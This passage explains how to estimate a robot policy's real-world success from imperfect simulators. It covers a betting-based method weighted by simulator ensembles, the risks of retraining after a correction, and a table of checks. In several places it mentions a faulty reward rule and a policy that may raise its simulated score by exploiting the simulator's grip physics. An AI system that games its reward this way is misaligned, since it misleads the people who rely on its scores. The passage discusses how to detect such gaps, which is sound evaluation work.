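The interval estimates the success rate by whatever standard the team uses to score the real trials. If the team scored the real cups with its faulty reward rule, the interval would centre on about 60%, the rate at which the rule credited runs on the physical arm. If a person judges the real trials by the true objective, the correction accounts for both the reward gap and the simulator gap.

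### Betting with simulators that don't match

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators in a different way. Before each real trial, their method bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The final estimate is an average of the real results in which larger bets carry more weight. A collection of simulators determines the size of each bet:

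bet = λ × |simulators' predicted average − current estimate| ÷ predicted variance

The maximum bet is 1, and λ controls the level of risk. After each trial, simulators that predicted the result well gain influence over later bets.

Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator needs to be informative but not necessarily realistic, so a varied collection of wrong simulators may be more useful than one that closely imitates the robot. They tested this with an arm that moved a bucket about ten centimetres. As simulators, they used simple probability distributions that contained no model of the arm. Most of the collections gave more accurate estimates than a plain average, particularly after more trials. A collection deliberately skewed towards low values did not help.

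The formula may explain this, because it gives new results less weight as the current estimate approaches the simulators' predicted average. For example, if the simulators predict an average of 0.40 with a variance of 0.04, and λ is 0.5, the bet is 0.5 when the current estimate is 0.44 but only 0.125 when it is 0.41. Giving new results less weight helps only if the predicted average is close to the truth, though a simulator with the wrong physics can still meet that condition.

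The bets also provide a warning sign. If the bets have no real advantage, an imaginary stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of growing to 20 or more by the end. A growing stake is evidence that the simulators are informative, but it doesn't give the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average. The method also produces no confidence interval. The evidence from the arm is limited because the 90 test sequences overlapped and came from the same 119 trials that supplied the reference value.

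### Training after the correction

Both methods evaluate a fixed policy. Suppose the cup team keeps its correction of −30 points and trains the policy further, until its simulated success rate rises from 70% to 90%. Using the old correction, the team would estimate a real success rate of 60%. But if the policy improved by relying more on the simulated shelf's grip, the real rate may still be 40% or may have fallen. The old correction accounts for the simulator's errors only in situations that the old policy reached.

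Using the corrected estimate as the training target would not solve this problem. Once training has used the 50 real results, they no longer provide an independent test. The team needs new real trials after it has finished training and chosen a policy. Even new trials can miss rare failures. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 trials.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
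|---|---|---|---|
| Score simulated runs by a second measure, or watch them | Reward gaps | Faults that nobody measures or notices | Staff time |
| Compare visits with a trusted policy's | Unfamiliar behaviour that may be an exploit | Faults in familiar situations; it also flags good new behaviour | A trusted policy and extra computing |
| Check energy and shorten the time step | Impossible physics and numerical errors | Plausible but wrong parameters | Little computing |
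| Vary the simulator's parameters | Policies that depend on exact values | Faults common to every version | More computing |
| Test in a second simulator | Faults specific to one simulator | Faults that both share | Rebuilding the task |
| Run paired real trials on the final policy | The average error in its simulated score | Rare failures and conditions outside the test | Often dozens of robot trials |
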